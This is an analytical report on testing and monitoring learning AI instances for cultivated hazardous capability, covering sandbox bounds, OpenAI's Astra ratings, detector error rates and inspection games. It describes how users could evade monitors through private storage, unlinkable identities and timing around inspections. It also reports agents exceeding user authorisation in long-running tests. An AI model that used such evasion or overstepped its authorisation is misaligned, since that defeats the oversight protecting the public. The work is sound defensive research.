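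Besides cultivating instances, evaluators could use the sandbox in other ways, such as putting in typical users to see how often ordinary work leads to bad behavior, or measuring how much effort an adversary needs to make a well-behaved instance misbehave. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a design for the sandbox but don't report building one. They identify two obstacles, both drawn from the mathematics of dynamical systems.

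One is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system, a small gap $\delta_0$ between two starting states grows roughly as

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. If the gap between two instances doubled with every session, a difference of 0.1 points would exceed 12 points after seven sessions. Matching the starting states ten times as closely would delay this by little more than three sessions. Nobody has measured such an exponent for a commercial assistant. The unstable results of Ye and colleagues at least suggest that the worry isn't idle.

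Chaos makes outcomes hard to forecast, but it interferes less with setting bounds on them. We can't predict London's temperature on a given day next year, but we know it won't be 60°C. Similarly, twenty instances may follow unpredictable paths and still all stay under some ceiling. Because the instances are sensitive to small differences, testers need many runs and can learn very little from a single disappointing one.

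The other obstacle weakens the bound directly. A system may have several *attractors*, stable end states it settles into depending on where it started. An agent that notes early on that a tool is useless may never use it again, and each task it does without the tool adds to its record of working that way. Pacchiardi and colleagues think stored memory could reinforce itself in this way. All twenty test instances might then settle at 55% while a different early history leads to 80%.

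The arithmetic for randomly sampled customers also applies to independent cultivation attempts. If none of twenty attempts ends in the dangerous state, the 95% upper limit on the share of attempts that do is about 14%. If the true share is 1%, there is an 82% chance that all twenty attempts will be clean, yet a thousand users who each try once would produce about ten dangerous instances.

Testers can improve these odds by deliberately varying the starting points, so that their attempts differ more than random ones would. But users don't sample at random either, and an adversary may look for the unusual histories that testers skipped. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that finding one path is enough to prove that another end state exists, but testers can't prove that none are left by trying more paths.

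Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers design learning mechanisms to avoid the problem. With a contractive update rule, for example, two instances that get the same experience become more alike over time, whatever their past. A developer could also stop an instance from accumulating experience beyond the point where predictions are reliable. This cap would make a bound much easier to defend, because testers could fill the store of experience to its limit and users could not exceed that limit on the developer's own service. It would also make the product less useful, and Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that nothing yet obliges developers to accept that.

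### When the released model is already over the threshold

All of this assumes the system starts below the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra, then about to be released, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, using previously unknown flaws both times.

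The bounding argument then has nothing left to prove, because every instance, cultivated or not, runs on a model with this competence, and testing one instance would establish that. The public's protection depends on whether an instance will use the competence for a given person. OpenAI therefore emphasises refusals, monitoring and restricted access. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and the company limits the most advanced functions to approved users.

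Cultivation still matters in this situation, mostly because it can make an instance more willing to comply. A stored file that makes refusals rarer is more useful to an intruder when the underlying model is more capable. Added competence still matters too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's success rate was 31.5% on a set of recently disclosed browser flaws, which leaves room for an instance that has learned from experience to do better.

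Worst-case testing can follow this shift and measure the safeguards instead. OpenAI already does a version of this with automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. A model that withstands 99% of single attempts would withstand all of a hundred independent ones only 37% of the time. To cover cultivation, testers would have to run such attacks on instances that already carry months of stored material, as well as on fresh ones.

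### A threshold not yet crossed

In biology, OpenAI places Astra at High but not at Critical, so a bound would still be useful. Critical means the model could help an expert develop a dangerous new biological threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI uses four prediction tasks as proxies for this level. For the tasks it trains the model to refuse, it also reports results from a "helpful-only" version, which lacks refusal training. Astra scored below the provisional threshold on all four tasks.

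The table gives the best score for each. The last column shows how much of the gap to a perfect score an instance would have to close to reach the threshold. The learning experiments use the same scale.

| Prediction task | Provisional threshold | Astra's best score | Share of the gap to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of variants of a viral vector | 0.600 | 0.528 | 15% |
| Effects of mutations in a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 33% |
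| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | 0.75 | 0.45 | 55% |
| Joint evolution of bacterial viruses and plasmids | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 | not comparable |

In those experiments, the best gains from stored experience closed 19% to 25% of the gap. A gain of that size would carry Astra over the first threshold in the table but not the next two. The comparison is crude because the gains came from quite different tasks. Experience also might not help with the packaging task at all, since three OpenAI models of different strength scored between 0.528 and 0.534 on it, which suggests that something other than the model may be limiting the scores. Crossing the threshold for one proxy also wouldn't by itself make a model Critical. OpenAI set most of the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise them.

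OpenAI describes its capability results, including these scores, as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that fine-tuning, longer runs and different surrounding software, among other things, could bring out more capability. In the notation above, it reports $\hat C$ but not $m$. The margin $m$ is also hardest to estimate at this level, because the user is an expert who may have knowledge and unpublished data that the testers don't.

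A similar question arises in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Sol, a weaker model in the same family that OpenAI places below Critical. Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time on the recently disclosed browser flaws. To match Astra's 31.5%, a cultivated Sol would have to close about 28% of the gap between its score and 100%, slightly more than the best result in the learning experiments. Astra's score isn't the threshold for Critical, and on a test of breaking out of sandboxes, Sol would have to close 43% of the gap to match Astra. Still, 28% is close enough to the best learning result that a developer might want to try cultivating Sol rather than assume the outcome.

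### Do developers test with accumulated memory and skills?

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe current practice as testing the version about to be released, together with fine-tuned versions and versions without safety training. These tests cover a user who retrains the model once but not one who teaches it something every day.

OpenAI applied the practice to "dots", a product built to persist, which it announced at the end of September 2026. Each dot is an always-on agent that runs on Astra, has its own cloud computer and takes on recurring work. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI assigns dots the same capability levels as Astra and refers readers to the tests of the model. This makes little difference in cybersecurity, because Astra is already rated Critical. In biology, where Astra is rated High, giving dots the same level assumes that nothing a dot accumulates could raise it to Critical.

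OpenAI tested how dots behave over a series of tasks. In one evaluation, an agent worked through an initial task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, all in the same persistent environment. With five intermediate tasks, evaluators flagged 8.6% of the runs because the agent exceeded what the user had authorised, for example by carrying information from one task to another. With ten, they flagged 19.7%. None of the violations was severe. OpenAI also gave agents simulated time budgets of up to a year and found little change in behaviour, but the model in those tests had only a deadline and a clock and did not have a year of stored experience.

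These evaluations measure what an agent tends to do, and the rise from 8.6% to 19.7% shows that a longer history can change the result. Testers could use the same environment to measure competence by replacing the office tasks with practice at a hazardous task, then testing whether the agent had improved at it.

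## Can unusual adaptation be flagged at a workable false alarm rate?

Worst-case testing shows what users could build, but a provider has to look at customers' instances to learn who has built it. A flag is an automatic check that runs on every instance the provider can access and marks those that deserve a closer look.

Nobody seems to have published a flag based on memory or skill growth with a measured error rate. The nearest evidence comes from detectors of harmful fine-tuning, misuse spread over many conversations, and abuse of a security product. At similar error rates, a flag would mark thousands of ordinary instances for every few cultivated ones. That may be good enough for choosing instances to test, but not for closing accounts.

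### Ten cultivated instances among a million

Suppose a test flags half of the cultivated instances and 1% of the ordinary ones. In a service with 1,000,000 instances, 10 of them cultivated, it would flag 5 cultivated instances and about 10,000 ordinary ones. An investigator who opens a flagged instance at random would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a cultivated one.

The general formula for this chance, called the positive predictive value, is

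$$PPV = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + f\,(1-p)},$$

where $Se$ is the sensitivity, $p$ the prevalence and $f$ the false positive rate.

A flagged instance has a one in 2,000 chance of being cultivated, compared with one in 100,000 for an instance picked at random, so the flag makes each pick fifty times as likely to succeed. When cultivation is rare, this improvement is close to $Se/f$, here 0.5 divided by 0.01. It barely depends on the prevalence, so we can estimate it even though nobody knows the prevalence.

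Whether the false alarm rate is workable therefore depends on what the provider does with a flagged instance. If it runs another automatic test on a copy, 10,000 false alarms use some computing, but if it suspends the account, 10,000 customers lose their work. For half of the flagged instances to be cultivated, at the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall 2,000-fold, from 1% to about 5 in a million.

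Published detectors can look much better than this because researchers usually test them where the target behaviour is common. *StepShield* (2026) tests detectors of rogue behaviour by AI agents. Its best detector, a language model that judges the agent's actions, caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, 60% of its alarms were correct. If the error rates stayed the same but only 10 instances in a million were cultivated, about one alarm in 5,900 would be correct.

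False alarms also add up over time. If the flag ran every month and its errors were independent from month to month, it would mark about 11% of ordinary instances at least once over a year.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. One with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, applied to the 10,005 flagged instances, would leave 4 cultivated and 100 ordinary ones. But this estimate assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and they probably wouldn't. An instance used by a professional penetration tester, who breaks into networks with the owner's permission, would probably set off both.

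### What a provider could watch

Cultivation takes many sessions, so it should leave traces. An instance's memory may grow quickly and deal mostly with one hazardous subject. The user may keep editing a skill for a hazardous task, or repeatedly correct the agent on that task. If the provider tests the instance regularly, it may see scores on hazardous tasks rise steeply.

Some signals relate more to what a model is willing to do than to what it can do. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of requests that the model has already refused, and for rapid shifts in what a user seems to want within a session. A user who is building up the model's competence may produce neither, especially if the model accepts the practice tasks.

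*Magnet* (2026) comes closest to describing a cultivation flag. It argues that current detection fails because it starts afresh with each session, and it recommends tracking what a user has progressively enabled the system to produce, separately from what the user seems to intend. This suits cultivation because someone can accumulate a hazardous capability without ever stating a purpose. It also means the flag will mark people who accumulate the same capability for good reasons.

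What a provider can observe depends on where the instance keeps its adapted state.

| Signal | Store held by the provider | Store on the user's machine, or encrypted with the user's key, while the provider runs the model | Model and store on private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth of memory on a hazardous subject | Observable | Only the parts loaded into a session | Not observable |
| Repeated edits to a hazardous skill | Observable | Only if the agent makes the edits or loads the skill | Not observable |
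| Repeated feedback on one hazardous task | Observable in conversations | Observable in conversations | Not observable |
| Near-duplicates of refused requests | Observable in conversations | Observable in conversations | Not observable |
| Steep rise in test scores | Observable if the provider can copy the state | Only if the user supplies a copy | Not observable |

The middle column follows from how these products work. A hosted model can use a local file only if the text reaches the provider's servers, normally in readable form. The provider can therefore inspect the notes the agent uses, if its contract with the customer allows that, but not the notes that stay on the local disk. It may see a skill only when the user puts it to use. Feedback is easier to observe because corrections pass through the conversation, wherever the agent later stores the lesson.

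When customised instances are public, outsiders can check them too. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes GPTracker, a system that collected more than 750,000 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure and publish in a store. Over eight months, researchers used the system to converse with these GPTs and score the replies automatically, then checked results by hand. They found thousands of GPTs that broke the platform's rules. Scanning on this scale is therefore possible, but people who cultivate an instance for their own use have no reason to publish it.

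### Why a rise in test scores is an expensive signal

A rise in hazardous test scores is the most direct signal of the five, because it measures competence instead of something that may accompany it. It is also noisy, because each test has some random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two tests of an unchanged instance has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the provider has to flag only rises of at least 9.9 points. This threshold will catch about half of the instances whose true scores have risen by 10 points, which gives the same error rates as the flag in the worked example.

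Raising the flag threshold to 18.7 points would cut false alarms to five in a million instances, but the flag would then catch only 2% of the instances with a true gain of 10.

Repeating the tests works better. If the provider runs each test nine times and averages the results, the random error falls to 1 point. A threshold of about 6.3 points then produces five false alarms and catches almost every instance with a 10-point gain. But comparing a million instances at two dates would take 18 million tests, and random sampling was supposed to avoid testing on that scale.

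Repeating the test also removes only the false alarms caused by luck. If 1% of ordinary instances have gained 10 points through honest work, the provider will flag them no matter how many times it repeats the test.

### Auditors for fine-tuned models

The best-measured method related to a cultivation flag checks models that customers have fine-tuned. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as an auditor. It could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a benchmark of harmful requests, and write code. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

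They tested the auditor on eight harmful fine-tuned models, made with published attacks that ordinary content filters miss, and on five benign ones. They ran 20 independent audits of each model. With all tools available and the threshold at 9, the auditor detected harmful fine-tuning in 56.2% of audits, with a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, it would flag five or six of the ten cultivated instances in the million, along with 10,000 others.

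The 1% is much less certain than the 56.2%. It comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%, or about 250 to 54,000 false alarms in a million instances. Even this range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five models, and audits of the same model tend to give similar results.

The auditor's method for finding the harmful models is directly relevant to cultivation. The table shows the auditor's detection rate with different tools at a 1% false positive rate.

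| What the auditor could do | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard benchmark of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Read the data, question the models and run the standard benchmark | 35.6% |
| Read the data, question the models and run a benchmark adapted to what it had read | 47.7% |
| All of these except the standard benchmark, plus a summary of the whole dataset and code | 56.2% |

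Asking questions alone was almost useless because many of the harmful models misbehaved only in particular circumstances. The auditor did much better when it first read what the model had learned and then designed a test based on it. A tester who has read a cultivated instance's saved skills would also know what to ask for. This method should work well for text stores because an auditor can read them directly and load them into a fresh copy of the released system for comparison.

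Other parts of the result carry over less well. The auditor could read a complete dataset, which a provider may never have for an instance that keeps learning. The attacks made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the auditor's benchmark measured how often they complied. An auditor looking for added competence would instead need hazardous tasks hard enough to show it.

Benign models can cause false alarms when their training has weakened their refusals. One model trained on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not especially helpful or coherent. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can also weaken refusals by accident. Egler and colleagues found that a better-equipped auditor noticed more of these flaws, which raised the scores of some benign models. Shao and colleagues studied a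 coding agent whose refusal rate fell by about 45 percentage points through ordinary repair work, so an auditor that looked for weakened refusals could flag many honest programmers.

Repeated auditing may reduce false alarms. When another copy of the auditor reviewed the reports of ten audits and could investigate further, it detected 49.4% of the harmful cases without a false alarm. A single auditor with the same two tools, reading data and questioning models, detected 5.6%, also without a false alarm. The improvement suggests that some false alarms come from one auditor fixating on a misleading detail. It doesn't show that the false positive rate is anywhere near 5 in a million, because there were still only five benign models.

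### Watching a user over many conversations

A flag on feedback would have to connect conversations that each look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a simple way to do this for a single user. A detector scores each request for harm, and a buffer keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to 30, no matter how old they are. A language model then reads the buffer and labels the user as harmful or benign.

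They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful user scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. With the buffer, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a large general model, and from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small safety model the researchers trained for the purpose.

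Flags with the same AUC can catch different shares of harmful users at a 1% false positive rate. If the scores of harmful users and other users followed bell curves of equal width, a flag with an AUC of 0.86 would catch about 21% of harmful users at that rate, compared with 6% for an AUC of 0.71. Real scores can differ greatly from this pattern. In experiments by Egler and colleagues, two sets of tools both had an AUC of 0.849, but one detected 23.1% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate and the other 35.6%. The set that detected the most at that rate had an AUC of only 0.811. For rare targets, a provider should ask for the sensitivity at a very low false positive rate, because AUC also includes performance at false positive rates too high to be usable.

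The users were simulated, with between 10 and 400 requests each. The harmless requests came from questions that leading models answer about hazardous subjects, so the detector couldn't rely on the subject alone. This makes the test more relevant to professional users than most tests are. Brown and colleagues also found that an attacker who anticipates the buffer can raise its false positive rate considerably.

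### Watching many accounts at once

Davis Brown also led a later project, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which describes a three-step monitor that looks for patterns across accounts.

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar requests from other sessions and users.
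3. When a request looks suspicious enough, or a cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether they belong to one harmful campaign.

Most requests never reach the third step, so about 99% of traffic suffers almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid hacking campaigns in recorded traffic from coding agents and web chats. With ten times as many benign conversations as harmful ones, the monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of campaigns, depending on its settings, and wrongly refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of benign conversations. A standard monitor, which examines one conversation at a time, caught 75.0% of campaigns with a false positive rate of 2.72%.

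With a hundred times as many benign conversations, the new monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns at a false positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for the standard one. At that rate, the new monitor would wrongly refuse about 400 of 27,200 benign conversations. Harmful conversations still made up about 1% of the traffic, a thousand times the prevalence in the example of ten instances in a million.

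The two rates also count different things, campaigns and conversations, so dividing them doesn't show how much more common the target is among flagged cases. A flag on an instance has to be right about a customer's whole history. If an ordinary customer has 30 conversations a month, each with an independent 1.47% chance of a wrong refusal, about 36% of ordinary customers would get at least one that month. The real figure would probably be lower, because false alarms tend to recur for the same people, but a provider still couldn't treat every customer with one alarm as a suspect.

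The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions. It also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, which it wasn't designed for, because people reuse variants of what they tried before. Months of practice on one kind of target might leave a similar pattern, which would help a search for cultivation. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that all monitoring of this kind weakens when the provider can't link activity to one user.

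### A flag in daily use

These detectors ran on simulated users or laboratory models. The security company CrowdStrike has tried anomaly flags on live customers, but to detect misuse of its own security platform, such as someone logging in with a stolen account and switching off the alarms. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*.

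The system first looks for statistically unusual activity, such as the use of a browser the user has never used. Unusual activity is often innocent, so a second stage adds points for signs that experts consider suspicious and subtracts points for reassuring ones. The company sets the alert threshold according to how many alerts its investigators can handle.

The system caught 39% of 28 known cases of abuse, while the company's hand-written rules had caught 4%. The researchers had tuned the system on the same cases, so the live trial is better evidence. Over five months, investigators reviewed 173 of the system's alerts and found that 23 (13.3%) were real, compared with 71 of 1,925 alerts (3.7%) from the rules. The rules had not raised any of their more serious alerts for 19 of those 23 cases. Although about six in seven of the new system's alerts were false, the company considered it good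 enough to expand because 35 alerts a month is manageable.

The live trial can't measure sensitivity because nobody knows how much abuse both methods missed. In the historical data, flagging the most unusual 20% of events included every known case, and flagging the most unusual 2.5% included about 40% of them.

The table shows how many instances three of these detectors would flag in the service with ten cultivated instances, if their error rates were the same there.

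| Detector | Cultivated instances marked | Ordinary instances marked | Improvement over a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of Egler and colleagues | 5.6 | 10,000 | 56-fold |
| Language-model judge in *StepShield* | 9.5 | 56,000 | 17-fold |
| Anomaly filter of Drew and colleagues, set to 2.5% | 4 | 25,000 | 16-fold |

The rates may not carry over exactly. The CrowdStrike system had confirmed cases to learn from, which a cultivation flag would lack at first. It also showed investigators why it had raised each alert, and the developers changed or removed features that kept producing false alarms. A provider could use instances cultivated by its own testers as its first confirmed cases, but these would represent only the methods the testers had thought of.

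### Forecasting where an instance is heading

All of these flags react to something that has already happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose *predictive monitors*, which would forecast an instance's abilities and tendencies from its current state and next inputs. Such a monitor might warn that an instance will probably pass a danger threshold within 20 sessions if its user continues in the same way. The researchers consider forecasting the main defence against deliberate steering, with sandbox testing in support.

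The training data would come from the sandboxes described earlier. Each simulated history provides examples of a state, the interactions that followed, and the abilities that evaluators measured afterwards. A model can learn to predict those abilities from the state and the interactions, even if nobody understands the mechanism. The monitor should also give an uncertainty estimate and flag any instance that becomes hard to predict or seems to be under deliberate manipulation.

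Flagging unusual adaptation remains a proposal. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to one related result, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a single session. Nobody has shown that such forecasts work over months of stored memory, and no error rates exist.

If learning instances are chaotic, a monitor trained in a sandbox may fail on real ones. Unpredictability would then be a poor flag, because many ordinary instances would be unpredictable. A monitor trained on simulated cultivators may also miss a real one who proceeds differently. Existing monitors have the same weakness because developers calibrate them on the released system. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such a monitor may raise alarms about things an instance has since learned to do properly, and overlook failures that didn't exist at release.

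One proposal is for the developer to pause an instance's learning, or return it to an earlier state, when a monitor can no longer predict its behavior. This makes false alarms less harmful, because a user loses less when an assistant stops learning for a week than when an account is closed. Undoing three months of notes, however, could do real damage to somebody's work.

### Penetration testers and biosecurity researchers

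A penetration tester may save procedures for finding weak points, correct her AI agent when an attack fails, and want the agent to do better next month. This is also cultivation, and her files may look just like an intruder's.

Better detectors don't remove this difficulty. Suppose 2,000 of the million instances belong to penetration testers, and a detector flags all of them, ten instances that belong to intruders, and no others. Its false positive rate is only 0.2%, far better than most of the published results, yet only one in 201 flagged instances belongs to an intruder.

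The published false positive rates may be a poor guide to how often a monitor would wrongly flag these customers. In their 2026 study, Brown and colleagues used a monitor whose rules allowed defensive security work but forbade exercises from hacking competitions. They did this to have a clear target for detection, and they don't claim that a real service should refuse such exercises. Students and professionals routinely practise on them, so a provider that adopted the rule would flag many of the people who are learning to defend networks.

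One of the benign models in the audit experiments had learned from insecure code written for teaching. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use such a model to obtain working exploits, so a high risk score isn't clearly wrong. Such a flag can correctly identify what an instance could do but wrongly suggest that its owner means harm. An assessment of whether hazardous competence exists among deployed instances should still count the penetration tester's instance. Someone could also steal it, as the attacker of June 2026 did with a developer's copy of Claude Code.

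Most of the evidence that separates the two is outside the instance. A penetration tester has a contract that names the systems she may attack, and a biosecurity researcher may have an employer, a laboratory and a safety committee. A provider could check these once and keep a list of approved specialists, much as OpenAI already does for the most advanced cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra. This would remove most of the 2,000 false alarms, but it would make a place on the list valuable to an intruder. Independent researchers, students and people in countries with few recognised institutions would have the most difficulty qualifying.

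There are probably fewer biosecurity researchers, and a missed case could do more harm, so a provider might accept a higher false alarm rate for them. The signals are also weaker, because feedback from laboratory work is slow and there are few repeated corrections to trigger a flag.

### The cost of reading stored memory

Flagging memory by subject matter requires software to read every customer's notes, and a person may then read the flagged ones. In the example, about 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong would have their notes flagged for closer reading. Those notes can include a user's illnesses, salary and quarrels. A penetration tester's notes may also describe weaknesses that her clients haven't fixed yet, and if the provider copies them for inspection, an intruder could steal them from a second place.

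Providers could limit the intrusion by looking only at how an instance uses its memory, not at what the memory contains. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) shows that this can fail badly. Its detector watched for a sequence typical of poisoned agents that leak data, in which the agent retrieves something from memory and then sends a message. The researchers tested it on 4,360 harmless sessions, in which agents recalled relevant facts and drafted or sent a status email to colleagues. The detector responded to recall followed by sending, whatever the purpose. A legitimate email and a leak involve the same operations and differ only in the address, which the detector was built to ignore.

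A cultivation flag based only on how fast a store grows or how often a skill changes would have the same problem, because a diligent accountant may edit her skills as often as an intruder does. The provider has to know what the notes are about to distinguish the two.

Intermediate arrangements are possible. Software could classify the notes by subject and pass on only a score, so that people read the text in only a few cases. The buffer that Brown and colleagues tested keeps at most 30 requests per user, far less than a full history, although a detector still has to score every request to choose them. Checking skills when the agent writes them, as SafeEvolve does, would avoid building a central archive. None of these helps much if customers who dislike the inspection move their notes to private storage, because the provider could then no longer inspect the notes of those users, honest or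 dishonest.

Stricter identity checks would make it easier to connect a user's activity over time, but Sun and colleagues point out that they would also reduce privacy and restrict access. A dissident or journalist may have good reasons not to give a provider their passport, and a well-funded intruder can often buy someone else's.

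## How should testing effort be divided among random, flagged and red-team instances?

A provider that can run 1,000 capability tests a year must decide which instances to test. Testing random instances shows how far ordinary ones have drifted since release. Testing flagged instances gives the best chance of finding someone who cultivates them on purpose. A red team, meaning testers who act as adversaries, can also cultivate its own instances. Testing these shows what users could achieve, and the same instances can help measure how much the flag misses.

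### Dividing 1,000 tests

Suppose 10 of the service's 1,000,000 instances are cultivated and the test never makes a mistake. If the provider runs all 1,000 of its yearly tests on random instances, it will find an average of 0.01 cultivated instances a year, or about one every hundred years.

The example flag catches half of the cultivated instances and produces a pool of about 10,000 instances, 5 of them cultivated. Testing 1,000 random members of that pool finds 0.5 cultivated instances on average, with a 41% chance of finding at least one.

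Testing only the flagged pool would therefore find the most offenders, but it would reveal very little about the other 99% of instances. The table shows some compromises. Its last column gives the 95% margin of error when the random tests are used to estimate the share of instances that have drifted noticeably, assuming the true share is 15%.

| Division of the 1,000 tests | Cultivated instances found, on average | Chance of finding at least one | Margin of error on drift |
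|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.01 | 1% | 2.2 points |
| 500 random, 500 flagged | 0.25 | 23% | 3.1 points |
| 200 random, 780 flagged, 20 red-team | 0.39 | 33% | 4.9 points |
| All flagged | 0.50 | 41% | No estimate |

The number of offenders found rises almost in proportion to the number of flagged tests, while the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of random tests. Going from 200 random tests to 1,000 cuts the margin by a little over half but removes nearly all the chance of finding a cultivator. A split close to the third row therefore seems reasonable. A margin of 5 points would show whether the share of drifted instances had doubled, though it is too wide to track small changes from year to year.

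The best division also depends on what the red team finds, which is a reason to start there. If the red team's best instance stays far below the danger threshold, finding cultivators matters less and the provider can move tests to the random sample. If the red team passes the threshold with little effort, more tests should go to the flagged pool. Each red-team instance may take months to build, so the 20 tests in the table are the smallest part of the red team's work.

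Random and flagged instances also need different tests. A random instance needs a broad set because the tester doesn't know what it may have learned, while a flagged one needs a test designed around its saved skills. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) models inspection with limits on which targets each inspector can examine, for example because a human auditor lacks the expertise or authority. A biologist on the testing team would be little help in testing a flagged instance whose saved skills are mostly network scripts.

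### Planting instances to measure what the flag misses

The table assumes that the flag catches half of the cultivated instances. A real provider wouldn't know what share its flag catches, and couldn't learn it from its random tests.

Suppose the provider has tested the whole flagged pool and found the five cultivated instances in it. The other five are among roughly 990,000 unflagged instances. A thousand random tests there would find 0.005 of them on average, and the provider would need about 198,000 tests to expect to find one. If the thousand tests find nothing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2,970 missed instances, so the flag's sensitivity could be anything from 0.2% to 100%.

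Even if the provider tested every instance in the service, it could not estimate the flag's sensitivity precisely, because there are only ten cultivated instances to measure it on. The provider would find that the flag had caught five of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81%.

A provider could get around this by adding some instances of its own. This suggestion is based on the arithmetic, and nobody appears to have published it as a method for AI instances. The nearest proposal is the sandbox training for monitors that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe, but they don't suggest placing such instances among real customers' instances. Doing so would take four steps.

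1. The red team opens accounts of the kinds that customers have and cultivates an instance in each, at an ordinary pace and against practice targets that it owns.
2. It tests a frozen copy of each instance, so that its competence is known. Some instances should be only slightly better than the released system and others much better.
3. The staff who run the flag treat these accounts like any others and don't know which they are.
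4. After some months, the red team counts how many of its instances the flag has marked, and how many the later test and any human reviewer then recognised.

If the flag marks 10 of 20 planted instances, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 27% to 73%. If it marks 50 of 100, the interval narrows to 40% to 60%. The sensitivity estimate also helps to estimate the number of real cultivators. If the flagged pool contains five and the flag's sensitivity is one half, the estimate for the whole service would be about ten. The wider sensitivity interval gives a range of 7 to 18, whereas the upper limit without the planted instances was nearly 3,000.

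The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the red team imitates real users. If real cultivators work more quietly than the red team and the flag catches only one in ten of their instances, five cultivated instances in the flagged pool would mean fifty in the service. To imitate real users more closely, the red team can vary its methods and include instances whose notes stay on a private computer. Those instances would also show how many more the flag misses when it can't access the notes.

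Planting instances is also risky because the red team would be keeping hazardous skills in a live service, where an intruder could steal them or a sharing feature could pass them on. Someone has to remove the planted instances from the count before the provider reports how many offenders it has found.

### Users who adapt to the inspection rule

In the calculations so far, users behave the same whatever the provider does. But a cultivator who learns how the provider chooses instances may change his behaviour to avoid being chosen. Game theorists have studied this problem since the Cold War as inspection games, in which an inspector who cannot inspect everything faces an inspectee who wants to break a rule without getting caught.

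*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation study, presents an early model in which an inspector can examine a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons parts from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Dresher pointed out that the other side may tamper with the population being sampled to make detection less likely. A user who moves his notes from the provider's servers to his own disk before a reassessment does the same thing.

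Chance matters in these games because a predictable inspector is easy to avoid. If a provider reassesses instances every January, a cultivator can remove his skills in December and restore them in February. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that an inspection game typically has a mixed equilibrium, in which the players randomize their actions with probabilities that neither side could improve on alone.

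von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended Dresher's model to repeated violations with different rewards and gave formulas that make the effect easy to calculate. Let $n$ be the number of periods left, $m$ the number of inspections left, and $b$ the penalty for getting caught, as a multiple of the gain from an undetected violation. The inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

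$$p = \frac{s(n-1,\,m-1)}{s(n,\,m)}, \qquad s(n,m) = \sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,b^{\,m-i}.$$

Suppose the provider can test one particular instance once in twelve months, its user wants to misuse it once, and the penalty equals the gain ($b = 1$). The formula gives each of the first eleven months a 1 in 13 chance of being the test month, and the last month a 2 in 13 chance.

The user can violate at once, or wait until the test is over and then violate safely. Either way, his expected gain is about 85% (11/13) of the gain from a successful violation. With a fixed test date, he would get the full gain. Random timing therefore helps only modestly when inspections are this rare, and a heavier penalty helps more. If the penalty is ten times the gain, his expected gain falls to 50% by the same formulas.

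In von Stengel's model, the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so a provider, which wouldn't know that number, doesn't need it. A provider also has one advantage over the inspector, because a user who doesn't know when his instance has been copied can't count the inspections, as the inspectee in the model does, and stop worrying about being caught once they are used up.

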